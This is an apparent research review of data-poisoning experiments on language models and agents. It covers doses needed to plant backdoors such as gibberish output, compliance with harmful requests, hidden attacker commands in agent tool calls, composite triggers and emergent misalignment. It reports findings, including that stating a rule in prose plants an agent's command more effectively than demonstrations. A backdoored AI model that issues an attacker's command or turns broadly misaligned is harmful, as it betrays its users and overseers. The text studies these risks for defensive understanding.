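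The explanation also limits what these experiments can show about complexity. Harmful answers are elaborate, but the model learned to write them from other data. GPT-3.5 could also already write German, and it translated its own training answers. The similar number of examples needed for the two behaviors therefore suggests that bringing out one existing ability takes about as many examples as bringing out another. It doesn't show how many would be needed to teach the model an elaborate behavior it couldn't already produce. A stronger test would use the same kind of poisoned examples on two models, only one of which had seen the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and compare how many each needed.

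### What a single question and answer leaves out

Most of these tests score a single reply to a single question. Souly and colleagues had their judge decide only whether the model complied or refused, so an accurate, detailed answer counted the same as a vague or mistaken one. The scores show that the backdoor made the model stop refusing, but not how accurate or detailed its answers were.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts to get around a model's safety training often take several turns, while the defenses they tested mostly faced single prompts. A user who receives a harmful answer may ask for clarification or the next step, and by then the trigger is further back in the conversation. The model could start refusing again, and the attack would still count as a success in a single-prompt test. Keeping the model compliant might take more examples, or examples of longer conversations.

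A single reply also doesn't require the model to act. In *SilentCall*, the hidden tool-call backdoor became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples, roughly ten times as many as it took to make Llama comply with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The experiments used different models and training data, and a lower learning rate could explain part of the gap. But the agent also had to produce a working call in the right format, which is a different task from answering a question that a model has learned to refuse.

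## How many documents does it take to plant an action in an AI agent?

In pretraining, about 500,000 poisoned documents made a small agent issue an attacker's command in half of its responses to requests containing a trigger. With a different trigger, 2,500 documents produced the command very rarely. In fine-tuning, about 1,000 poisoned examples were often enough. These numbers are well above the 250 documents needed for gibberish and the hundred or so examples needed for harmful requests. But the planted action in both agent experiments was a fixed command, so an elaborate response can't explain the higher numbers.

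### Half a million documents

Hu and colleagues trained agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design. At the main dose, about 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The post-training data was clean, and the team ran each set-up with three random seeds.

They tried two triggers. One is a rare string that an attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other is any file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. For each trigger, they prepared about 1,000 test requests and sampled 32 responses to each.

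Hu and colleagues report two measures of success. Pass@32 is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 responses contains the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contain it. They emphasize Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is closer to the attack success rates in most other experiments.

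The table gives the results after all post-training, for the more successful of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

| Model | File path, Pass@32 | File path, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The agent with the 92.7% in the last row therefore issued the command about half the time. With the rare string, a model of the same size issued it in less than 2% of responses.

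The two measures together also show how evenly the backdoor worked. If every request had the same chance p of producing the command in a single response, we would expect

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

For the 4B model and the rare string, p is 1.8%, which would give a Pass@32 of about 44% if p were the same for every request. The measured figure is 10.5%, and differences between seeds explain only a little of the gap. So the model had learned something that worked on a minority of requests and hardly ever on the others, rather than a general rule that it applied with low probability everywhere. Among requests where the command appeared at least once, it appeared in about 17% of the responses.

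All three model sizes trained on the same amount of poison, but it had a stronger effect on the larger models. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. They expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though they lacked the resources to test this. If they are right, the number of documents needed would fall as models grow.

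The random seed also made a large difference. With the file path, Pass@32 for the 1.7B model ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs that differed only in their seed.

Clean post-training made the backdoor appear more often. Right after pretraining, Pass@32 for the 4B model and the file path averaged 30%, with one seed at 1.3% and another at 85%. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92%, and the later stages barely changed it. A raw pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format that the test uses, so it may score low even if it has learned the association. The pretraining scores therefore can't show how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed.

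### What happened at lower doses

The team reduced the dose for the 4B model with the rare string, using one seed at each level.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The first row comes from the best of the three seeds at that dose, so the drop looks steeper than it would for a typical run. At 2,500 documents, 1.4% of requests is about 14, and 0.07% of responses is about 22 out of 32,000. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably had a tiny effect, but a dose twenty times larger did no better. Hu and colleagues attribute that reversal to noise in single runs.

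They ran further tests with each model on a corpus matched to its size (15, 40 or 100 billion tokens). With 250 documents, the agents did not issue the command in any of five runs. Only one of those runs used the 4B model, and it tested only the file path. With 2,500 documents, the 0.6B model reached 0.1% Pass@32 on the rare string and zero on the file path. They tested the 1.7B model at this dose only with the file path, and it also scored zero.

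In one of these runs, a 1.7B model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% Pass@32 with the rare string. The 1.7B models in the main experiment averaged 4.0%, and none passed 10%, although they trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents at four times the poisoning rate. Neither the count nor the rate can explain the difference. The random seed could be responsible, or the extra clean text in the main experiment's longer training may have weakened the association.

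These results don't give a minimum dose for a backdoor that works on most requests. Only the 4B model with the file path achieved that reliably, and the team tested that combination at only two doses. The backdoor never worked with 250 documents and worked 92.7% of the time with about 500,000. The minimum could be anywhere between those doses, which differ by a factor of about 2,000.

### Why stating the rule worked better than demonstrating it

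How the poisoned documents were written made a large difference at the main dose. One kind demonstrates the behavior through transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The other kind states the rule in ordinary technical prose, as if describing how a system is supposed to work.

| 4B model, 0.1% poison | Rule stated | Rule demonstrated |
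|---|---|---|
| File path, Pass@32 | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| File path, Pass@1 | 50.9% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, Pass@32 | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, Pass@1 | 1.8% | 0.0% |

This is surprising, because a transcript looks much more like the situation the agent will eventually be in. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of replying to a certain sort of conversation. Post-training then supplies many clean conversations of the same sort with normal replies, which can overwrite the pattern. A statement, they suggest, teaches something more like a belief about what the trigger calls for. Clean conversations never mention the rule, so they don't contradict that belief. Instead, they train the model to act on what it has learned, including the planted rule.

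The idea comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on documents that assert a claim so that it behaves as if the claim were true. The file-path results fit this idea fairly well. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked about as well on paths absent from the poisoned documents (92.0% Pass@32) as on paths included in them (92.2%), so the model had learned a kind of path rather than a list of specific paths.

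A mismatch in chat formats could also explain why the demonstrations rarely worked. The team wrote the transcripts in 32 public chat formats but left out the one the finished agent would use, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. A model may have learned the demonstrations in those formats and then failed to carry them over to a new one. Documents in plain prose have no chat format, so they don't depend on a match. Testing the finished models in one of the 32 formats would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If post-training did overwrite the demonstrated pattern, it must have done so during supervised fine-tuning, because the success rate for demonstrations was already about 3% at the end of that stage and stayed there.

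The statements also came in 50 writing styles, and the demonstrations in only 20. I doubt this difference explains much of such a large gap.

The number of documents needed to plant a behavior depends partly on how the documents teach it. With the same trigger, command and models, Pass@1 for the file-path backdoor was several hundred times higher after half a million statements than after half a million demonstrations. Testing only demonstrations might have suggested that pretraining poison can't plant an agent's actions at any practical dose. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues were also demonstrations, in the sense that each one showed random tokens following the trigger. Their 250 documents and the 2,500 in the agent experiment therefore differ in teaching method as well as in the behavior taught.

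### The same amount of text as gibberish

The 2,500 agent documents contained 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. But the gibberish backdoor worked in every run, while the agent produced its command in only 0.07% of responses.

The agent attack looks even less efficient than the gibberish attack when we count updates. Hu and colleagues pretrained on roughly 122,000 batches of about 786,000 tokens each. If we scatter 2,500 poisoned documents among them, nearly all land in separate batches, so the model made about 2,500 updates that included some poison, against about 250 for gibberish. But each of those 2,500 updates included a much shorter piece of poisoned text, and the command was only a small part of it. Most of the poison's effect on an update presumably comes from tokens that are hard to predict without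 the trigger, and a long run of random characters has far more of them.

The complete failure at 250 documents is weak evidence that a command is harder to plant than gibberish, because those runs may have used too little text. At 200 tokens each, 250 agent documents contain only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the gibberish dose. Zhang and colleagues found that even gibberish didn't survive post-training at 100,000 tokens.

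At 2,500 documents the gap is real, but three other things changed along with the behavior.

**Post-training.** Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor before any post-training, while Hu and colleagues tested their command backdoor after it. But post-training in general can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived it with only a million poisoned tokens, while Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor had ten million in the 50,000-document run and reached only 0.8% Pass@32. The content of the post-training also differed. Nearly half of Hu and colleagues' supervised examples, about 67,600 in all, were terminal or coding tasks, and the model went through them five times. Many of them taught it the correct command for requests very similar to those in the test. Such training competes with the command backdoor much more directly than training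 on ordinary conversation competes with a gibberish backdoor.

Souly and colleagues needed only an average rise in perplexity to count their attack as successful, and almost any random output counts as gibberish. The agent's response counts only if it contains a command with the attacker's exact web address. On the account based on prior knowledge, the model gives an arbitrary string a very low probability at first, so it has more to learn from each document. Having to remember the address is arguably a kind of complexity, but it has nothing to do with acting as an agent, since a chatbot taught to recite the same line would have to remember it too.

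In the gibberish test, the trigger comes directly before the point where the output should change. In the agent test, the trigger is a rare string inside a block of context attached to an unrelated task, such as checking when some files last changed. The model has to abandon that task to issue the command.

The file path was tested on easier requests. They were about setting something up, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural way to do that. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded requests to download or install anything. So the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects the requests as well as the triggers. When the team reran the rare-string tasks without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses. They describe no matching control for the file path, in which a setup request names a different path, so we can't tell how much of the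 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much on the kind of request.

The two lines of work are most comparable at the 0.1% poisoning rate, where both teams used demonstrations in chat formats and tested models after post-training. Gibberish appeared in up to 100% of replies, while the command appeared in at most 0.1%. I think this is decent evidence that the command was harder to plant in a lasting way. It is much weaker evidence about why, since an exact address, an unfamiliar chat format and direct competition from clean examples would each make the command harder to plant.

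### A thousand examples in fine-tuning

*SilentCall* contains the most thorough dose experiment on an agent's action. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which could already use tools, to add one fixed tool call to its normal work once the date in its instructions reached a certain year. It trained 161 models, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. It counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the call in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

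By this standard, 63 of the 161 runs succeeded. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples did, and success became common at about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data predicted success poorly. Runs with 35–45% poisoned data succeeded less often (6 of 17) than those with 25–35% (22 of 48).

However, neither 1,000 nor 2,000 poisoned examples guaranteed success. At one setting, with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, and only the last two count as installed. *SilentCall* notes that 2 successes in 4 runs are compatible with a true probability from about 7% to 93%, so it gives no success probability for any particular dose. The figure of 750 is also only the smallest dose that worked in these runs, and a smaller one might occasionally work if more seeds were tried.

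The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, did not show which runs had succeeded. The four runs' final losses were within 0.007 of each other. This makes sense because each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with a different date and one extra call, so learning the backdoor would help the model predict only a small part of the text.

This construction may also help explain why the dose was so high. Each poisoned conversation could have an almost identical clean counterpart that taught the opposite, with only the date to distinguish them. Bowen and colleagues' code backdoor, which most of their models failed to learn, had the same feature.

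Having many poisoned examples in each batch doesn't explain why *SilentCall* needed more of them. Souly and colleagues' Llama model learned to answer harmful requests from 100 poisoned examples in a single pass of about 31 batches. A *SilentCall* run just below the threshold, with the largest clean set, makes roughly 240 updates over two passes, and nearly every update includes several poisoned examples. That run failed despite having more poisoned examples and more updates that included them. The experiments used different models, though, and *SilentCall* trained only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole network. Its sweep also covers only one model size, one command and one trigger.

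The useful dose also had an upper limit, which depended on the amount of clean data. With 795 clean examples, in all 11 runs where the backdoor was installed, the model also made the call without the trigger, at a median rate of 94%. With 3,181 clean examples, all 23 installed backdoors produced the call almost only when the trigger was present.

### Actions that take several steps

Both experiments plant one fixed command, so neither tests an agent that works toward an attacker's goal over several steps or adapts to what it finds.

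There is a simple reason to expect multi-step behavior to cost more. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the probability of a whole malicious run as a product, in which each factor is the probability of the next malicious step given everything that has happened so far:

P(run) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

If an agent has a 90% chance of taking each of eight steps, it completes the whole run 43% of the time. To complete the run 90% of the time, it needs a chance of about 98.7% at each step. If reliability grows with the number of poisoned examples, reaching a 90% success rate will take more examples on a test that scores the whole run than on a test that scores one step.

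But the attacker doesn't have to teach every step. In one of Yang and colleagues' backdoors, a shopping agent that receives a request for a certain kind of shoe adds a brand name to its first search and then buys from that brand. The agent learns from clean data how to search, compare and buy. Once the first search has returned only one brand, normal shopping usually leads to a purchase from that brand, so the later factors in the product are close to 1 without any help from the poison. In another version, the agent shops normally until the brand appears in the search results, then picks it without considering the alternatives.

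Yang and colleagues did vary the dose, from 0 to 50 poisoned examples in a data set with about 350 ordinary shopping runs, and concluded that agents are highly vulnerable to such backdoors. If a few dozen examples can redirect a shopping trip of several steps, that is far fewer than in the *SilentCall* experiments, where fewer than 750 never installed even a single fixed call. The comparison is loose, since the models, the training and the share of poison all differ, but we would expect the opposite result if behaviors with more steps needed more poisoned examples.

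Another early attack, *BadAgent* (2024), made a shopping agent buy a particular product whenever it saw a page listing that product. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts the number of malicious examples at no more than 500, with success rates above 85%. Those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data for the task. At that poisoning rate, which an outsider could hardly achieve, the attack needed at most 500 examples.

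The more recent *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies how to choose which examples to poison, also uses a multi-step setting. It tests a backdoored Qwen3-4B shopping agent on 100 new goals in a simulated store, with up to 15 turns for each. The fine-tuning set had 202 examples, fewer than 202 of them poisoned. Training made 30 passes over the full set, which is another reason not to compare the number of poisoned examples with a count of pretraining documents that a model sees once.

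*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study of multi-step agents, tests attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive a simulated car. The attacks tamper with an agent's plan, retrieved memories or tool outputs while the agent is running. The study also implements *BadAgent*, which originally worked through fine-tuning, as a change to one component of the running system. Its results show what happens after a trigger enters an agent's workflow, but they don't measure how many documents it takes to put a backdoor into the model.

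They are still useful for thinking about steps. Across five open models, one attack on the planning stage succeeded 12–19% of the time on question answering and 92–98% of the time on driving. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding, because each bad driving decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. The attack worked less often on the closed models they tested, succeeding 14–58% of the time on driving. So in some tasks, an attacker might cause a long chain of harmful steps by planting only one.

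This wouldn't help with behavior that an agent has to work out anew each time, such as writing a different hidden flaw into every program it edits, because no single step starts the rest. Hu and colleagues single out this untested case as particularly concerning.

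## Does a complicated trigger cost more examples than a complicated response?

A complicated trigger can need more examples than a complicated response, because a model learning a backdoor has to learn when to act as well as what to do, and learning when to act is sometimes harder. The tool call in *SilentCall* and the security flaw that Bowen and colleagues planted were both fixed responses tied to a date. Both seemed to need more than the 100 examples that Souly and colleagues used to teach Llama to answer harmful requests after a fixed phrase.

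Comparisons between simple and complex backdoors usually change both the trigger and the response at once, as Lamerton and Roger's did. Suppose a model needs 50 examples to learn a trigger that is a fixed phrase and 500 to learn one that depends on a judgment about the user. Suppose it also needs 50 examples to learn a fixed response and 100 to learn a varied one. If these numbers add up, the simple backdoor needs 100 examples and the complex one needs 600. The varied response accounts for only 50 of the 500 extra examples, so attributing the whole difference to it would greatly overestimate its effect.

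### Triggers with several parts

An early experiment combined a complicated trigger with a simple response. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built backdoors meant to work only when two ordinary words both appeared, one in the instruction and one in the text it referred to. In one task, the model had to name the emotion in a short message, and the backdoor made it give the same emotion every time.

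A model trained this way may give the planted answer when only one of the words appears. To prevent this, the team added "negative" examples, which contained part of the trigger and had the normal answer. The models then gave the planted answer when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement they had never seen in training. To stop that, the team added three more kinds of negative example, making five in all, each with as many examples as the poisoned set. The emotion task had 480 poisoned examples (3% of the 16,000 training examples), so it needed 2,400 negative examples just to teach the model when not to give the planted answer.

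GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, largely learned the planted response before it learned the condition for giving it. With 160 poisoned examples, it gave the response to 82% of prompts with the full trigger, but also to 33% of those with only the instruction word. With 480, those rates were 96% and 3%. Halving the number of negative examples while keeping the 480 poisoned ones raised the rate for prompts with only the instruction word back up to 35%.

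A trigger with more parts could require many more training examples. If a trigger has n words and each has its own place in the prompt, there are 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions of it, which is 2 for two words, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. A model would probably generalize from some of these to the rest, but Huang and colleagues expect false alarms to become hard to prevent when a trigger has many parts. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that each word of a two-word name had some effect by itself, and that reversing the two words made the backdoor much less effective.

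### Did larger models need more poison?

Huang and colleagues concluded that larger models were harder to attack. They reported that Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters needed poisoning rates of about 3%, 5% and 10% to learn the emotion backdoor reliably. The table gives the success rates. Even a clean model names the attacker's chosen emotion about 16% of the time.

| Poisoned examples | 7B | 13B | 30B |
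|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (1%) | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 480 (3%) | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 800 (5%) | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 1,600 (10%) | 100% | 98% | 100% |

This is weak evidence for an effect of size. The smallest model did worst at the lowest dose, and the largest model's 10% figure comes from a single dip at 800 examples. BLOOM, which is about the size of the smallest Llama, had a similar but smaller dip, from 94% to 77%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn the negative examples too well and treat the trigger words as a sign to answer normally. If so, the dips come from the difficulty of the condition and may have little to do with size.

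Later studies found that larger models were no harder to poison, but mostly under easier conditions. Souly and colleagues used single fixed phrases, and the trend that Bowen and colleagues found was clear only for the two behaviors that had no separate trigger. If larger models were harder to poison only when the trigger was intricate, neither study would have detected it. Huang and colleagues also used older models and trained only a small set of added parameters, while the gibberish experiment trained whole models from scratch.

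### Poison that works only when diluted

The clean data can determine whether a model learns the condition at all. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a certain first name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by a copy of itself, an effect known as subliminal learning. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, it never answered in German, even when the name was present.

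They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts that included the name and for none that didn't.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. A copy trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture, still never answered in German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. The name was necessary, since removing all names from the training data brought the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings tested.

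They found the same effect with three other kinds of poison.

| Poisoned examples | Behavior measured | Poison alone | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| Outdated bird names | Writing as if in the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Gaming a scoring rule | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 7% | 16% |
| Mislabeled digits with a white patch | Mislabeling other digits that have the patch | 10% | 61% |

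In the third experiment, the poisoned examples came with a system prompt that openly asked for the unwanted behavior. Developers sometimes train with such a prompt, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model will associate the behavior with the request and behave normally without it. The clean examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so adding clean ones meant removing poisoned ones. A model trained on 970 poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples, that rate more than doubled to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%.

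Some of these figures overstate the effect a little. The misalignment rates come from the most misaligned of five checkpoints in each run. For the bird names, a human checked a sample of answers that the judge model had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55% of them.

The clean data also has to resemble the poison. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the model stopped answering in German. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 6.0% when the clean data was math problems, no higher than with poison alone, and 9.7% when it was general instructions.

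### A worked example with two features

The researchers explain the effect with a small regression model. A poisoned example shows the trait and has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). A clean example has the same task but neither the trigger nor the trait. A student trained only on poisoned examples can't learn which of the two features the trait belongs to.

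Let T be the share of the trait that the student attributes to the task, and G the share it attributes to the trigger. An ordinary question doesn't involve number lists, so G alone determines how much of the trait appears when the name is present. Leaving out random noise, training makes this total as small as possible:

nₚ(1 − T − G)² + q·n꜀·T² + aT² + cG²

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The first term is the error from not showing the trait on poisoned examples, and the second is the error from showing it on clean ones. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because a network represents a whole kind of task more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task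 takes a smaller change. For illustration, they use a = 50 and c = 1,500.

With poison alone, attributing the whole trait to the trigger would carry a penalty of 1,500, and attributing it to the task a penalty of only 50. The student therefore attributes nearly all of it to the task, and the trait doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the penalty on the task from 50 to 100,050, which makes the trigger much the cheaper explanation. The total is smallest when

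G = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

With 5,000 poisoned examples, G is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 matching clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and G stays at 0.03.

We can also use the formula to find how many poisoned examples it takes for the trigger to receive half of the trait.

| Matching clean examples | Poisoned examples needed for G = 0.5 |
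|---|---|
| 1,000 | No number is enough |
| 1,500 | 46,500 |
| 3,000 | About 2,950 |
| 10,000 | About 1,760 |
| 100,000 | About 1,520 |

When clean data is plentiful, the number of poisoned examples needed approaches c, which depends on how strongly the model represents the trigger. In the regression, c is inversely proportional to the square of that strength, so a trigger represented half as strongly would need four times as many poisoned examples. The regression treats the trait as a single quantity, so it can't be used to estimate how many examples a more complex response would need.

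The formula also wrongly predicts that poison alone will always leave G near zero. Gemma-3-4b-it, another open model, began to answer in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. The formula doesn't account for the training algorithm either. When the researchers used plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, Gemma never answered in German.

### What a poison count leaves out

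Gemma's results show how much clean data can matter. When trained on 2,500 poisoned lists and 97,500 clean ones, it gave German answers to 92% of prompts containing the name, though only one run tested this. Without clean lists, 100,000 poisoned ones produced an average peak of 76%, and it took 200,000 to reach 100%. With the same model, trigger and response, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 90% differed by a factor of more than 40, so a poison count can't be interpreted without knowing the rest of the training data.

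This can be reconciled with the finding of Souly and colleagues that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because their poison already came with plenty of contrast, such as the ordinary text before the trigger in each gibberish document and the refusals that accompanied the harmful answers. In the regression model, more clean data makes little difference once there is enough of it. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 clean examples reduces the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 14%.

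Too much clean data can also weaken the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, two Qwen runs peaked at 10% and 24% German when trained with 25,000 clean lists, but at only 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor never worked in batches of 64 or fewer examples, although smaller batches gave the model more updates. The backdoor seems to need about one poisoned example per batch on average. The gibberish backdoor worked even though the vast majority of its batches contained no poison.

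A forum post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, argues that its attack depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the count. In its experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000 (both 40% poisoned). This doesn't settle the matter, because the result would be the same if the count mattered and 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough.

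### Changing one part at a time

The effect of the trigger is easiest to see when the response stays the same, as in Fu and colleagues' test of eight triggers for mentioning one company. *Homeopathic Learning* includes a smaller comparison, in which the poisoned examples gave risky financial advice and the response was general misalignment. With 30,000 clean examples, 1,500 poisoned ones produced misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was a system prompt telling the model to be malicious. When the trigger was a meaningless tag, 6,000 poisoned examples produced misaligned answers only about 40% of the time. The malicious prompt is longer than the tag but is already related to the behavior, which presumably makes it easier to learn.

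A trigger based on meaning doesn't necessarily need more poisoned examples than one based on a surface pattern. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports success at a fixed poisoning rate of 5% whether the trigger is a change in formatting or a topic.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to vary both the trigger and the response. It combined several kinds of trigger with different responses in about 800 fine-tuned models, most of them with 10% poisoned data. The triggers included a single word, a phrase giving the year, a group of names for one president and a style of slang. The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each response in six models from four families.

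| Response | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling a harmful prompt "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answering harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Writing in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Writing negatively about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The one-word label is the simplest response, and it was usually the most successful or close to it. But the 8B model learned to answer harmful requests much better than it learned to give the label. In the last row, the trigger is the person being discussed, with no special word or phrase. Those backdoors often worked better than the ones that used an inserted trigger to change the tone of any answer. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which backdoors succeeded. These are success rates at a given dose, so they don't show how many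 examples each combination needs.

The names trigger was less precise than it appeared. Hughes and colleagues trained the 8B model on various names for one president, but it also responded to the names of two others, with success rates of up to 97%. It had learned a broader condition than they intended, something like "a prominent US politician". As with Huang and colleagues' two words, a complicated trigger can seem to need few examples because the model has learned a simpler one. Detecting or correcting this takes further contrasting examples.

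In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues paired the two-part trigger of Huang and colleagues with a richer response, writing negatively about a topic. On a negativity scale from 0 to 1, the clean Llama-2 model scored 0.13. With 5% poison, the average score over three topics was 0.12, so the backdoor had no visible effect. The average rose to 0.18 with 33% poison and 0.33 when all the data was poisoned. In the 2023 experiments, 10% poison was enough for almost perfect success with a fixed label or sentence on models of about this size.

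That is some evidence that a more complicated response needs more poisoned examples when the trigger design stays the same. But the two measures are very different, since a label either matches or doesn't, while negativity is a matter of degree. Even the best attack that Das and colleagues tested averaged only about 0.5. The quality of the poisoned answers mattered too. Of two attacks that used the topic itself as the trigger, one scored 0.40 at 5% poison with answers written by GPT-4, and the other scored 0.13 with answers written by Llama-2.

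The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs probably isn't a fixed amount for the trigger plus a fixed amount for the response. Li and colleagues found that when the response was a wrong label, the attack's success rate often approached 100% whatever the trigger. When the response was a change in sentiment, success depended on the trigger, and they suspect that numbers such as years make weak triggers. In *Phantom Transfer*, the poison made models favor a religion when the prompt mentioned a certain president. When the two were swapped, the models didn't learn to favor the president when the prompt mentioned the religion. Both backdoors used the same two concepts, so how well a concept suits its role as trigger or response can matter as much as how complicated it is.

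## Can a small set of documents give a model a coherent persona or agenda?

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples about one narrow subject can make it behave maliciously on many others. Researchers who planted something closer to an agenda mostly used tens of thousands of examples, and some of their models rarely showed the planted behavior when the test conversations didn't resemble the training data.

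A disposition is a tendency that affects a model's answers on any subject, such as a tone, a persona or general hostility. An agenda is a goal that the model pursues across different situations and over many steps. A hostile model can give a hostile answer to each question without keeping track of anything. A model that secretly promoted a company's interests would have to praise its products in one conversation, play down a scandal in another, and behave normally whenever the company had nothing to gain.

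### Bad advice and general ill will

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with training data on other subjects. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For every question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave them 44 test questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or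 unethical.

Training on wrong answers in any single field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers in the same field didn't. For example, after training on bad car advice, one model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The researchers chose the figure of 6,000. To test fewer bad examples, they kept the total the same and replaced some of the bad examples with good ones. Misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples (1,500) for health advice, but it took 75% (4,500) to produce even mild misalignment with insecure code. The team says this isn't a lower bound, since other poisoning attacks have worked with much smaller shares. Because the number and share of bad examples fell together, their effects can't be separated in this experiment.

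A disposition planted this way may be easy both to install and to remove, because further training on good examples undoes the effect. When the team continued training the model on secure code after its 6,000 insecure answers, about 120 examples cut misalignment to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with code. Yet the 1,500 secure answers mixed into the 75% set hadn't prevented misalignment. Good examples seem to do more when they come after the bad ones, much as clean data weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors most when it followed the poison.

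### Selecting a character the model already knows

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then "steered" the model with each feature by adding it to the model's internal activity or subtracting it.

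Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

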